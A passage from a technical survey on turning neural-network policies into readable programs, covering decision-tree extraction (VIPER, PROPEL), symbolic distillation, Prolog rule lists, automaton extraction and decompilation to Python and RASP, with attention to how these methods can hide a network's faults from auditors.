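Imitation makes the search for a program easier because the distance between the program's actions and the network's is a simpler target than the reward for a whole race, which can change erratically after a small edit to the program.

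One resulting program controls acceleration. With its two branches merged where they are identical, it reads:

```python
if -0.001 < track_pos < 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40

acceleration = (3.97 * (target - rpm)
              + 0.01 * sum_of_last_five(target - rpm)
              + 48.79 * (previous_rpm - rpm))
```

This program reads only two of the car's 29 sensors, the ones for position across the track and engine speed. It aims for a slightly higher engine speed when the car is almost exactly on the center line. The large last constant makes it react strongly to changes in engine speed. When the car is centered, the output is about 0.16 if the engine speed holds steady at 0.40, but about −0.33 if the speed has just risen from 0.39 to 0.40, even though the engine is still below its target.

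Verma, Murali and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds, and "none" means the search found within twelve hours no program that could finish.

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS without `if` | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| No network to imitate | 2:07.09 | none |
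| No queries about the program's own laps | none | none |
| No sketch | none | none |

The sketch and the queries in step 4 were both essential. The `if` mattered much less. Programs without one were only 0.04 seconds slower on the easier track and about six seconds slower on the harder one.

The programs drove differently from their teacher. On Aalborg, the NDPS program took 49 seconds longer per lap, and its steering varied far less (standard deviation 0.25 against 0.90). NDPS also used reward to choose a starting program and to decide when to stop searching, and it preferred programs with fewer branches when lap times were within a second of each other. These choices make sense if the program will do the driving, but they are a drawback for someone auditing the network, because a search that favors good driving may remove the faults the auditor is looking for.

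### Editing a program one piece at a time

*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) starts from a general language of arithmetic, comparisons and `if`, rather than a sketch tailored to one kind of controller, and improves a program through repeated edits. Each edit replaces a piece of the program with a new expression of limited depth. The new expression can contain the old piece, so programs can grow far larger than a single search could reach. A type system tracks whether each expression produces a number or a truth value and rules out edits that make no sense. The method tries all the remaining edits, keeps the program whose actions are closest to the teacher's, runs it to collect more states, and repeats.

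The researchers tested this on a pendulum that a motor must swing upright and balance. The teacher was a small network with two hidden layers of 24 units. After four rounds, the method found a program that could do the task. In ordinary notation, with θ for the pendulum's angle from upright and ω for its angular velocity, it is:

torque = sin θ × cos(exp(sign(ω + exp(cos θ)² − 1)))

`sign` outputs only 1 or −1 (apart from 0 at the exact boundary), so the cosine is about −0.91 or 0.93. The program therefore switches between two torques, −0.91 sin θ if ω is greater than 1 − exp(2 cos θ) and 0.93 sin θ otherwise.

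By round 56, the search had found a program of 121 tokens (function calls and their arguments). It resembled the network more closely but performed only slightly better and was much harder to interpret. An engineer who wants a working controller would choose the short program, but the choice is harder for an auditor because the extra tokens describe things the network does.

In another experiment, the teacher was a handwritten program that the language could express exactly. After ten rounds, the search had found a similar and effective policy but not the original, probably because the data included few observations from some regions. The paper also warns that a teacher may make mistakes in states it rarely visits. DAgger-style queries pass those mistakes to the student as correct answers. Copying these mistakes is harmful when the aim is good control, but an auditor would want to see them.

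### VIPER: imitation weighted by what is at stake

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed the VIPER algorithm to produce decision trees small enough for automatic proofs. In words, the algorithm is:

```
D = empty
student = the network
repeat N times:
    run the student for M episodes and record the states it enters
    label each state with the network's action; add the pairs to D
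    draw a training set from D, choosing each pair with probability
        proportional to V(s) - min Q(s, a)
    student = a new decision tree fitted to this training set
return the tree that did best in validation
```

The extraction uses DAgger's loop, with the trained network in place of the demonstrator. CART, a standard algorithm, grows each tree by repeatedly choosing the test that best separates the actions.

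The weight in the sampling line is VIPER's main addition to DAgger. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the network takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. V(s) is the expected return if it follows that policy from s onward. The difference between V(s) and Q(s, a) for the worst available action measures how much a mistake in s could reduce the expected return.

Suppose a driving network has these values:

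| State | Q(left) | Q(straight) | Q(right) | V(s) − min Q(s, a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty straight road | 97 | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| Cliff edge on the right | 90 | 30 | 0 | 90 |

VIPER draws each cliff state 30 times as often as each road state. If D contains 300 road states and 10 cliff states, both groups have a total weight of 900, so cliff states make up about half of the training set instead of 3%. CART is then much more likely to use its tests on states where a wrong turn would be disastrous. However, the weight depends only on the state, so in a cliff state, going straight counts as an equally large error as turning right, even though going straight loses less reward.

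Bastani and colleagues justify the emphasis on return with an example in which the student that agrees more with the teacher earns much less. The teacher walks left along a row of states and moves down at one of them to collect a large reward. A student that always goes left disagrees with the teacher only in that state, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. Another student always goes right and disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere, yet it reaches a reward at the other end that is nearly as large.

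They also prove a performance bound for a version of DAgger with this weighting. It replaces the factor u in Ross and colleagues' bound, which measures the most harm a single mistake can do, with a weighted error that stays small if the student is accurate in critical states. The proof requires a convex loss function, which decision trees lack, so VIPER uses the weighting without the guarantee.

VIPER produced much smaller trees than DAgger in Atari Pong. It needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. The trees took numbers such as the ball's position and velocity as input, although the network they were trained to imitate took images of the screen.

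Tree size also varied greatly between tasks. For a cart that moves to the right while balancing a pole, a tree with three nodes (one test and two actions) got a perfect score. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree kept about 96% of the network's return (4,014 against 4,189) but had 9,757 nodes, nearly 4,900 of them tests.

Recent trees cover a similar range. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, extracted a tree with 199 nodes from a network that reconfigures a power grid. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states and one of its top three in 99.9%. A forest of 100 trees, with 190,628 nodes in total, matched the preferred action in only 63.3% of states. The researchers suspect that random variation in the training labels affected the forest more. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent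 Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), the trees for a team of agents had about 1,800 tests per agent at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) adapts VIPER's weighting to teams by using the value of the team's joint situation, so that all the trees learn from the same critical states.

A network cloned from demonstrations has no Q-function. For networks that output action probabilities, Bastani and colleagues use Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) instead. If V(s) is the value of the most likely action, the weight is the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 give a weight of 4.5, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.29. A cloned network's probabilities estimate how often the demonstrator would take each action, so the weight reflects how consistent the demonstrator was, which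 may have little to do with how serious a mistake would be.

### When the language cannot express the teacher's policy

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) describes the representation gap as the case where the student's language cannot represent the teacher's policy. Querying the teacher more cannot close this gap.

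Suppose a network in the corridor has correctly learned A, but the student's language can test only the walker's position. The program that agrees with the network most often over all 100 states moves right in cells 0 to 4 and left in cells 5 to 9. It matches the network in 70 states, but the walker eventually steps back and forth between cells 4 and 5 and never stops at a coin. Program B matches the network in only 46 states but succeeds when the coin is at cell 9. An auditor who read the closer imitation would wrongly conclude that the network hovers around the middle of the corridor, when that behavior is due entirely to the limits of the student's language.

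A student can also lack information that the teacher has. *RAIL* (2026) analyzes cases in which two states look the same to the student, but the teacher can distinguish them and acts differently in each. The student must treat both states alike, so it cannot match the teacher in both. It can imitate the teacher perfectly if the teacher's action depends only on what the student can observe. RAIL trains the teacher to account for the student's limits.

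Imitation can miss a good program even when the language contains one. Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, compared an imitation method with their own method, which learns programs from reward alone. They measured a simulated robot's final distance from its goal as a fraction of its starting distance. In a maze, the fraction was 0.33 for the program learned by imitation, 0.11 for the neural network it imitated and 0.10 for the program learned from reward. On a course with hurdles, the fractions were 0.67, 0.43 and 0.03. Qiu and Zhu conclude that the program closest to a network may not be a good policy, because networks and programs represent policies so differently.

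### PROPEL: keeping the teacher near the programs

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the gap by changing the teacher. Their method, PROPEL, alternates between two steps:

1. In the update step, PROPEL holds the current program π fixed and adds a small neural correction f. The combined policy is h(s) = π(s) + λf(s), where λ is a small number. Reinforcement learning trains only f.
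2. In the projection step, PROPEL queries h and extracts a new program that imitates it, with DAgger-style rounds. This program becomes the next π.

The small λ keeps the combined policy close to one that the language can already express, so each projection needs to change the policy only slightly. The paper proves that projection errors do not accumulate across rounds, assuming the cost is a convex function of the policy.

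The researchers ran 25 trials on each of five racing tracks. On G-Track, PROPEL's programs had a median best lap time of 94 seconds, compared with 108 seconds for NDPS, which uses a similar language. PROPEL's decision trees had a median of 78 seconds, compared with 84 seconds for VIPER's trees, and were about as fast as a neural network. The difference between the methods was greatest on Alpine-2, the longest track. The neural networks crashed in 92% of trials there, and NDPS and VIPER, which had imitated these networks, crashed equally often. PROPEL's programs crashed in 16% of trials and its trees in 36%.

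PROPEL succeeded partly because it started from a slow, simple handwritten controller that never crashed in these tests. When it started from a trained network instead, the resulting programs failed on several tracks.

PROPEL trains the teacher and the program together, so it can produce a readable policy for deployment, but auditors cannot use it to explain an organization's existing network. Its corrections also depend on a reward, so engineers who have only demonstrations would need to supply one.

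### DiPRL: making a mixture of programs discrete

Neural network training makes many small adjustments to numbers, but a program either contains a branch or does not. Qiu and Zhu therefore train a weighted mixture of all the programs in a grammar up to a certain depth, and replace each hard `if` with a smooth transition between its branches. After training on reward, their method keeps the most likely choice at each point in the grammar and fine-tunes the resulting program.

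Converting the mixture into a single program can discard behavior the task needs. Suppose the mixture in the corridor gives a weight of 0.6 to Program C, which moves right or stops, and 0.4 to Program A. When the coin is behind the walker, the mixture moves left with probability 0.4 at each step, so it eventually reaches the coin. If the conversion keeps only C, the more likely program, the walker never reaches the coin. Fine-tuning C's numbers cannot fix this, because C has no branch for moving left.

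Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, measured this loss on the hurdle course. The mixture earned an average reward of 250, the discrete program −849, and the same program after fine-tuning −444. Their method, DiPRL, makes the mixture nearly discrete during training by adding a penalty on its entropy,

H = −∑ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the weight of program i. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.67, and weights of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. The share of the mixture lost by keeping only the heaviest program is at most 1 − e^(−H), so low entropy limits the damage. An automatic adjustment keeps the penalty weak early on, when training still needs to explore different programs, and strengthens it later.

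DiPRL's final program earned 724 on the hurdle course. In a maze, the mixture trained by Qiu and Zhu's method earned 363, but its score fell to −506 when it was converted into a discrete program. DiPRL's program earned 220 in the same maze. These scores are averages over only three runs, and some of the scores for Qiu and Zhu's method varied widely.

Hu and colleagues also ran VIPER with a maximum tree depth of 6. On LunarLander, its trees scored 164, their teacher 283, and DiPRL 260. VIPER did better on two simpler tasks, Acrobot and MountainCar, so learning without a teacher is not always an advantage. DiPRL's language has no loops, and Hu and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand its programs. DiPRL learns from reward, without a network to imitate, so like PROPEL it can replace an opaque policy but can't be used to inspect one.

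### Whose stakes determine the weights

VIPER can be used to inspect an existing network, but its weighting may be a problem for audits. It concentrates accuracy in the states where the teacher's value function predicts a large loss of value from mistakes, and those may not be the states that matter for the intended goal. This concern is an inference from how the algorithm works, not an experimental finding.

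Suppose the reward for the driving network penalized crashes but did not depend on how closely the car passes cyclists. The network's estimated return might be 100 for passing close, 99 for leaving more room and 97 for slowing down. The weight would be 3, the same as on the empty road. A tree that leaves more room when the network passes close would be penalized very little in training, and an auditor who read the tree would approve a network that passes dangerously close.

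With a cloned network, VIPER can give the lowest weight to the states where the demonstrations are least informative, which are the states in which A and B differ. For example, if the network's action probabilities are nearly equal when the coin is at cell 4, VIPER will rarely draw that state.

An auditor could repeat the extraction with equal weights, or with weights based on their own view of which states matter, and compare the trees. The new trees would probably be larger. In Pong, DAgger's unweighted tree was about ten times as large as VIPER's at the same score, which Bastani and colleagues attribute to VIPER's focus on critical states. A VIPER tree may therefore be short enough to read partly because it leaves out detail about states that get little weight under the network's value function.

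## Distilling a network into formulas and logical rules

Symbolic distillation fits formulas or logical rules to a network's inputs and outputs. The results can be much shorter than decision trees. A tree represents a smooth response as a series of steps, so it needs many branches to imitate a network that brakes harder as a gap closes, while a formula can express the same behavior in one line. As with NDPS, selecting the formulas or rules for performance can hide the network's faults.

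### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression looks for a formula that fits a set of data without fixing its shape in advance. Ordinary regression might assume a straight line and estimate its slope, whereas symbolic regression must also discover whether the relationship is a straight line. It treats each formula as an expression tree, with operators where the tree branches and variables or constants at the ends. The tree for 0.5g − 0.2b has seven nodes:

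```
          -
        /   \
       *     *
      / \   / \
   0.5   g 0.2  b
```

Genetic programming keeps a population of such trees. It scores each one, favors the better trees as parents, and creates new formulas by swapping branches between two parents or slightly changing a constant. Another approach trains a neural network to write formulas one symbol at a time. After each batch of formulas is scored, training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely.

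The score usually combines a formula's error with its length. Suppose an auditor is studying a network that imitates human drivers and controls a car's acceleration. The variable g is the gap to the vehicle ahead minus the desired gap, and b is 1 when the dashboard brake light is on and 0 when it is off. The auditor queries the network in four states and considers two formulas:

| g | b | Network's output | 0.5g | 0.5g − 0.2b |
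|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −2 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.7 |

The short formula has three nodes and a mean squared error of 0.02, while the long one has seven nodes and no error. If the search adds a penalty of λ per node, they score 0.02 + 3λ and 7λ. Lower is better, so the search picks the short formula whenever λ is above 0.005. That formula describes a sensible driver who keeps a steady distance. Only the long formula shows that the network also responds to the brake light, which is the mistake de Haan and colleagues documented.

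An auditor can reduce this risk by asking for the Pareto front, the set of formulas that no other formula beats on both error and length. Reading these formulas from shortest to longest shows which variables are added as the fit improves. A variable that should not be in the rule is worth investigating even if it barely reduces the error.

### Imitating the network or maximizing reward

Hein, Udluft and Runkler's *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017) compared two ways of evolving formulas. One fitted them to a trained network's actions. The other instead selected formulas that achieved a high return in a simulation learned from recorded data. Both kept the best formula at each level of complexity, measured as a weighted sum in which a variable or an addition counts as 1 and an `if` as 5.

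The two methods did about equally well on mountain car, a task in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The return-driven search found a successful policy with a single symbol, the car's velocity. This policy pushes the car in whatever direction it is already moving. The network had a complexity of 1,581 on the same scale.

On a benchmark with the noise and delayed effects of industrial plants, the formulas trained to imitate the network failed badly, while those optimized for return outperformed the network at complexity 11 and above. Hein and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted the learned simulation and that the simple formulas generalized better to the real system. An auditor could not detect this overfitting from the return-optimized formulas, because they never imitated the network.

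In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained networks to use few internal signals, then applied symbolic regression to components inside them. The method recovered known force laws and found a new formula for the concentration of dark matter in a simulation. These networks modeled physics and did not choose actions, but the work showed that formulas can describe parts of a network's computation as well as its final output.

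*Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021) trained a neural network to generate control formulas. For tasks with several simultaneous actions, it started from a trained policy network and distilled it into formulas one action dimension at a time. The formulas outperformed seven deep reinforcement learning algorithms on average across eight environments.

### A Prolog program that outperforms its teacher

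*From Black Box to Executable Logic* separates imitation from improvement, so the effect of each is visible. It produces programs in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of logical rules. In its main test, KeyDoor, an agent on a grid must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in the next room. There are 16,944 reachable states, few enough to query the network in all of them. The method has three stages:

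1. Extraction records the network's most likely action in every reachable state.
2. Induction builds an ordered list of rules. It repeatedly adds the rule that best combines covering many states with predicting the right action, giving more weight to states the network visits often. A default action covers whatever remains.
3. Expansion tries adding, reordering or deleting rules, and keeps a change only if the program's exact return increases.

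In plain English, one finished program reads as follows, with the first applicable rule determining the action:

```
1. a route to the goal is open                -> follow it
2. on the key, door closed, goal in next room -> pick up
3. a route to the key is open                 -> follow it
4. beside the door with the key               -> open the door
5. carrying the key, route to the door open   -> follow it
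6. not beside the door                        -> pick up
7. otherwise                                  -> move up
```

Most of this is easy to follow, though rule 6 has no obvious purpose. The program is also less transparent than it looks, because its route-finding procedure is a building block that the researchers wrote and supplied themselves. "Follow the route" may therefore overstate how general the network's navigation skill is.

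The study ran the method on 15 well-trained networks and 15 whose training had stopped early. With the well-trained networks, six rules were enough to achieve the best possible return in every run, and expansion made no changes. The unedited programs, which only imitated the networks, already did slightly better than the networks because their general rules corrected the networks' occasional mistakes.

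When the teachers were undertrained networks, the unedited programs earned a typical return of 0.60 and did worse than their teachers in 10 of 15 runs. After at most two edits, all 15 programs outperformed their teachers, with 14 reaching the optimum of 0.812 and the other reaching 0.811. Their disagreement with the networks' preferred actions rose from 29.2% to 31.5%, with each state weighted by how often those actions would lead to it. The paper therefore describes the result as a repaired program rather than a faithful copy.

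Another mismatch between teacher and student is that the networks sample actions from their output probabilities, while the programs copy only the most likely action. For the undertrained networks, always taking the most likely action worked much worse than sampling. An auditor therefore needs to know which version the organization will deploy.

A small experiment suggests that readable rules can help locate a fault. The researchers gave three of the weaker programs to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and asked it to diagnose and repair them. Claude noticed that the rule for walking to the key had an unnecessary condition about the door, which left the agent stuck beside the door without the key. All four edits it proposed increased the return, and the three programs reached the optimum. To find out whether the network had the same fault, an auditor would still need to query it in the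 states where the agent got stuck.

### Where rules transfer and where trees win

In a second test, DoorKey, performance on new grid sizes depended heavily on the vocabulary. The researchers distilled networks trained on an 8 × 8 grid and ran the resulting programs on 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids. The Prolog programs, with a median of nine rules, scored 0.947 on the smaller grid and 0.988 on the larger one, close to the networks' 0.950 and 0.978. Decision trees did about as well when they could use similar relations, such as the direction of a route to the key. Trees that used absolute coordinates scored zero on both new sizes, although they had more than 350 leaves.

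The advantage came from the relations rather than from Prolog, since the relational trees and the Prolog programs both transferred well. On the original grid, the Prolog programs matched the networks' actions in only about 91% of held-out states, compared with 99% for the relational trees. The built-in route-finder could work on any grid, whether or not a program reproduced the network's choices exactly.

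Prolog rule lists lost their advantage on tasks described by a few physical measurements. On CartPole, where the maximum score is 500, ordinary trees and VIPER-style trees scored on average 78.5 and 76.2 points higher than the rule lists, and they won in all 15 runs. They also won every run on Acrobot, by about 15 and 14 points. These tasks have no objects or relations to describe, so each rule reduced to a set of thresholds, and choosing better thresholds did not close the gap on average.

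The study also calculates how fast such rules can multiply. Suppose a network's decision depends on a slanted boundary across d inputs, and the rules divide each input into B intervals. The smallest possible disagreement between the rules and the network shrinks in proportion to 1/B, while the number of cells along the boundary grows in proportion to B^(d−1). Halving the disagreement therefore multiplies the number of boundary cells by about 8 with four inputs and by 128 with eight. Real networks may have boundaries that are easier to approximate, but a formula that combines several inputs can avoid this growth if its shape matches the boundary.

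### DeRAN: one action dimension at a time

DeRAN distills controllers for mobile phone networks. These controllers take in many measurements and choose many actions at once, which would make a direct search difficult. In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested DeRAN on an indoor 5G network with 14 phones. The two tasks were dividing radio capacity among three types of traffic and deciding when a phone should switch to a neighboring cell.

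DeRAN first combines the raw measurements into four or five named concepts, such as channel quality or the load on a cell. Experts name the concepts and choose which measurements each may use, and small neural networks learn to calculate the concepts' values. DeRAN then distills each action dimension separately. If there were 1,000 candidate formulas for each of the three capacity shares, a joint search would cover a billion combinations, while three separate searches would cover 3,000 formulas in total.

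For the capacity task, a neural generator writes formulas and receives a higher score the more closely they match the teacher's outputs. A limit on tree depth keeps them short. One formula determines the priority of traffic that cannot tolerate delay:

priority = 1.74s + 1.26s² + 0.62sl − 0.74q,

where s is the stress on this traffic, l is the load and q is the channel quality, all between 0 and 1. With l and q at 0.5, raising s from 0.5 to 1 increases the priority from 0.97 to 2.94. An operator can see at once that the controller responds more than proportionally to stress. For switching cells, DeRAN produces rules instead. One of them switches if the neighboring signal is sufficiently stronger and the neighboring cell is not too busy.

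Formulas fitted separately may violate joint constraints on the actions. For example, the three capacity shares must add up to the whole, so DeRAN rescales them if they don't. It also uses a small neural network to estimate the risk that an action will cause poor service. If the estimated risk is too high, DeRAN replaces the action with one that worked in a similar past situation.

The complete system earned 78% of the teacher's reward on the capacity task and 87% on cell switching. Its formulas for the capacity task contained 56 symbols, compared with 532 for a decision-tree method that earned less reward. Without the named concepts, the system earned 58% of the teacher's reward on the capacity task and 54% on cell switching.

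DeRAN also met its service targets more often than its teacher, but the formulas alone did not. On the capacity task, the table shows how often phones missed their targets:

| Controller | Throughput too low | Delay too long |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| DeRAN | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| DeRAN without corrections | 17.6% | 15.8% |

Someone who reads only the formulas would therefore miss the part of DeRAN responsible for its good service. The concepts also need checking, because they are trained to help reconstruct the teacher's outputs, not to match an independent measurement of "stress". Lu and colleagues examined which measurements influenced each concept and found patterns consistent with the names, which supports the labels but does not prove that a stress value of 0.5 means what an operator would expect.

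### Transformers that write formulas

A search normally starts from scratch for each network. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (Wang, Bulitko and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to write a formula directly from examples of an agent's behavior. The agents live in a simulated world where they look for grass, reproduce and die. Each has a small neural network that receives 11 numbers describing its surroundings, energy and age, and selects one of five actions.

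The researchers generated 450,100 random formulas, ran each on random inputs, and trained a transformer to recover the formula from 64 pairs of inputs and actions. The transformer had 5.4 million parameters and saw no evolved agents during training. They then tested it on 243 relatively successful agents. The transformer took an average of 0.63 seconds to write a formula, or 4.08 seconds with a more thorough search. Either way, its formulas were more accurate on average than those from a 45-minute genetic search.

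An example from a preliminary experiment shows what such a formula can reveal. For one agent, the transformer wrote:

argmax(grass to the left, grass above, grass to the right, age)

Argmax returns the position of the largest value, and the four positions correspond to moving left, up, right and down. The agent therefore moves left, up or right, depending on which has the most grass, unless its age, scaled to between 0 and 1, exceeds all three grass values, in which case it moves down. The formula does not include the grass below and never makes the agent stay in place. A reader who expected a simple search for food would immediately notice the odd role of age.

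The formula matched the network on 509 of 512 random inputs. Each input's 11 numbers were drawn independently rather than taken from the agent's experience in the simulated world, where the combinations may have been quite different. The result is therefore strong evidence about how the network responds to random inputs, but weaker evidence about how it behaves in that world.

Wang and colleagues also used formulas to change the agents. At intervals, an agent distilled its network into a formula, then either trained the network to imitate that formula or sent it to another agent to learn from. In a small preliminary world where the only formula allowed was to always move toward the most grass, the agents appeared to live longer. That formula was useful, but it contained no information about any particular agent, because every network would have produced the same one. The benefit disappeared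 in a larger world with the full range of formulas.

### Improving a program can hide the network's fault

The corridor shows how little editing it takes to make a program misleading. Suppose a network has learned Program B, which walks right to the wall regardless of the coin, and distillation recovers B exactly. An expansion stage that rewards stopping on the coin could add one rule at the top:

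```
if position = coin then stop
else if position < 9 then right
else stop
```

If the walker starts at cell 0 and the coin is equally likely to be in any cell, this edit raises the success rate from 10% to 100%. The edited program still agrees with the network in 91 of the 100 states, because the edit changes the action only when the walker is on the coin in cells 0 to 8. The network's fault is in the other nine states, so an auditor of the network needs the unedited program.

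The edits can still help by identifying states to check. In the corridor, the auditor can query the network in the nine states that the new rule affects. If the network outputs "right", the edit has exposed a fault in the network, and if it outputs "stop", the edit has corrected a distillation error.

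## Translating the network's own computation into code

Extraction and distillation check whether a program's actions match the network's, but not how the network chooses them. Suppose one network in the corridor compares the walker's position with the coin's, as Program A does, while another has memorized the correct action for each of the 100 states. Both networks act identically in all 100 states, so a method that looks only at actions could return Program A for both. If the corridor grows to 20 cells, the first network still finds a coin at cell 15. The second has no stored action for states with a coin there, but someone who had read Program A would not expect it to fail.

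Decompilation is meant to tell such networks apart by deriving a program from a network's weights and internal computation. So far, researchers have managed this only for small networks, most of which perform a single task with a known correct answer.

### Learning an automaton through queries

Early work dealt with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update their memory, a list of numbers, with each item. A finite automaton also reads a sequence item by item, but its memory holds only which of a limited number of states it is in. The state machine with the modes SEEK and REST is a finite automaton with two states.

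*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L\*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton through two kinds of queries. A membership query returns the network's output for one sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on all sequences and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample, which is a sequence on which they differ.

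Suppose a recurrent network controls the walker and receives only one fact at each step, whether the walker is on the coin or off it. L\* starts with short sequences:

| Inputs so far | Network's output |
|---|---|
| none | walk |
| off | walk |
| on | stop |
| on, off | stop |
| on, on | stop |

The output after "on" differs from the output at the start, so the automaton needs a second state. Once the walker has been on the coin, neither input changes the output, so a third state seems unnecessary. L\* therefore proposes the SEEK and REST machine and makes an equivalence query. If the network resumes walking after three steps off the coin, the sequence "on, off, off, off" is a counterexample, because the automaton outputs "stop" and the network outputs "walk". After more membership queries, L\* proposes a four-state automaton that counts the steps since the walker left the coin.

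Nobody can compare an automaton with a network on infinitely many sequences, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the equivalence query. They divide the network's possible memory values into regions and treat each region as a state, which gives a second, cruder automaton. They run this automaton and the one from L\* on the same sequences until the two disagree, then check the network's output on the sequence where they disagree. If its output differs from the L\* automaton's, that sequence is a counterexample. Otherwise the regions are too coarse, and the method splits one of them.

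Every counterexample found this way is genuine, but the search can stop too early. In one of 54 tests on randomly generated languages, it accepted a two-state automaton that described the network poorly. The method uses the network's memory only to decide where to look for counterexamples. It answers every query from the network's outputs, so the automaton still describes the network's behavior rather than its mechanism.

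Looking inside the network made the search for counterexamples much more effective. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognize balanced parentheses. The automata extracted by their method agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training sequences. When they searched for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automata agreed with the two networks on 87% and 94% of the sequences.

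Their most useful result for an auditor came from a failed extraction, which produced no readable program but showed that the network had learned the wrong rule. The network was trained to recognize simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The method never produced a good automaton for this network. Its last proposal had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training examples.

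### State machines from game-playing policies

In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) applied a related idea to policies. They ran a trained recurrent policy and recorded its memory and its processed view of the screen at each step. They trained two small networks to compress these records into codes whose entries are all −1, 0 or 1, and to rebuild the records from the codes. With these networks inserted into the policy, all information about the past and the screen has to pass through a limited set of codes. The researchers listed which code followed which, then used a standard algorithm to merge the states that behaved alike.

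For one Pong policy, this reduced the number of states from 373 to 3 and the number of distinct observations from 372 to 10, while the score stayed at a perfect 21. In the resulting machine, the current observation alone determines the action, so the policy doesn't use its memory.

By contrast, the machines for the Bowling and Freeway policies never use the screen. The Freeway policy always moves up. The Bowling policy plays a fixed opening sequence and then repeats a loop. Koul and colleagues note that this is not obvious from watching it play. The games were deterministic, so a memorized sequence worked every time. Like Program B, which never reads the coin's position, these policies could score well without the information a person would expect them to use.

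The machines could also fail to reproduce something the network did. In Breakout, a player who clears the first board must press a button to continue. The network pressed it and scored 773, but the machines timed out and scored between 377 and 423. This moment is rare in the recordings, so the codes had not preserved the information needed to handle it.

Making a machine smaller can also make it less informative. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that the merging step could combine states with different meanings. They instead started from the unmerged machine and simplified it while preserving the policy's main decision points.

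### MIPS: from memory to Python

An automaton lists transitions one by one, which becomes unwieldy when the states represent numbers. MIPS, a method from Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, replaces the list with formulas. It has four steps:

1. It searches for the smallest recurrent network that performs a task perfectly.
2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form without changing what the network computes.
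3. It looks for whole numbers or bits in the network's memory. If one memory value only ever takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, these equal 0.2 + 1.5k for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the network is probably storing the whole number k.
4. It tabulates how these numbers change at each step, finds the shortest formulas that fit the table, and puts them in a Python loop.

For the addition of two binary numbers, the network's memory formed four tight clusters, enough for two bits. With clearer variable names, the resulting program is:

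```python
carry = 0
output = []
for c, d in zip(s, t):
    digit = carry ^ c ^ d
    carry = carry + c + d > 1
    output.append(digit)
```

The symbol `^` gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The code adds the digits in one column and carries to the next if necessary, as children learn to do at school. One of the two bits in the network's memory was the carry.

Step 2 strongly affects how readable the code is. For a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without this step produced a program that starts with values such as `a = 198` and `d = 483` and contains lines like `next_b = b - c - d - e + x + 480`. With step 2, the program stores the last five numbers in five variables and adds them. Both programs give the same sums for every list. The same network can therefore be translated into programs that are easy or hard to read, depending on how the translator represents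 the network's memory.

MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of the 62 tasks that a network had learned perfectly. Some of the failures came from noise, since a few wrong entries in the table are enough to prevent a simple formula from fitting. Others came from networks that store continuous quantities, as in the task of finding the most frequent number in a list. An auditor would face a further obstacle in step 1, because an organization's existing network is unlikely to be the smallest one that can do its job.

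### RASP and its two main operations

Other decompilation work deals with transformers, which process a sequence of tokens, such as characters or words, and use a mechanism called attention to move information between positions. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer.

Engineers can compile any RASP program into a transformer, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes, although the result often has more layers than it needs. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, train a modified transformer that converts directly into a readable program. Neither technique can explain an existing ordinary transformer.

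Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, developed a method that can. Its target language is a dialect called D-RASP, in which two operations represent attention:

- `select` gives a score α(i, j) to each pair of positions. The score measures how relevant position j is to position i, based on their tokens, their places in the sequence or earlier results.
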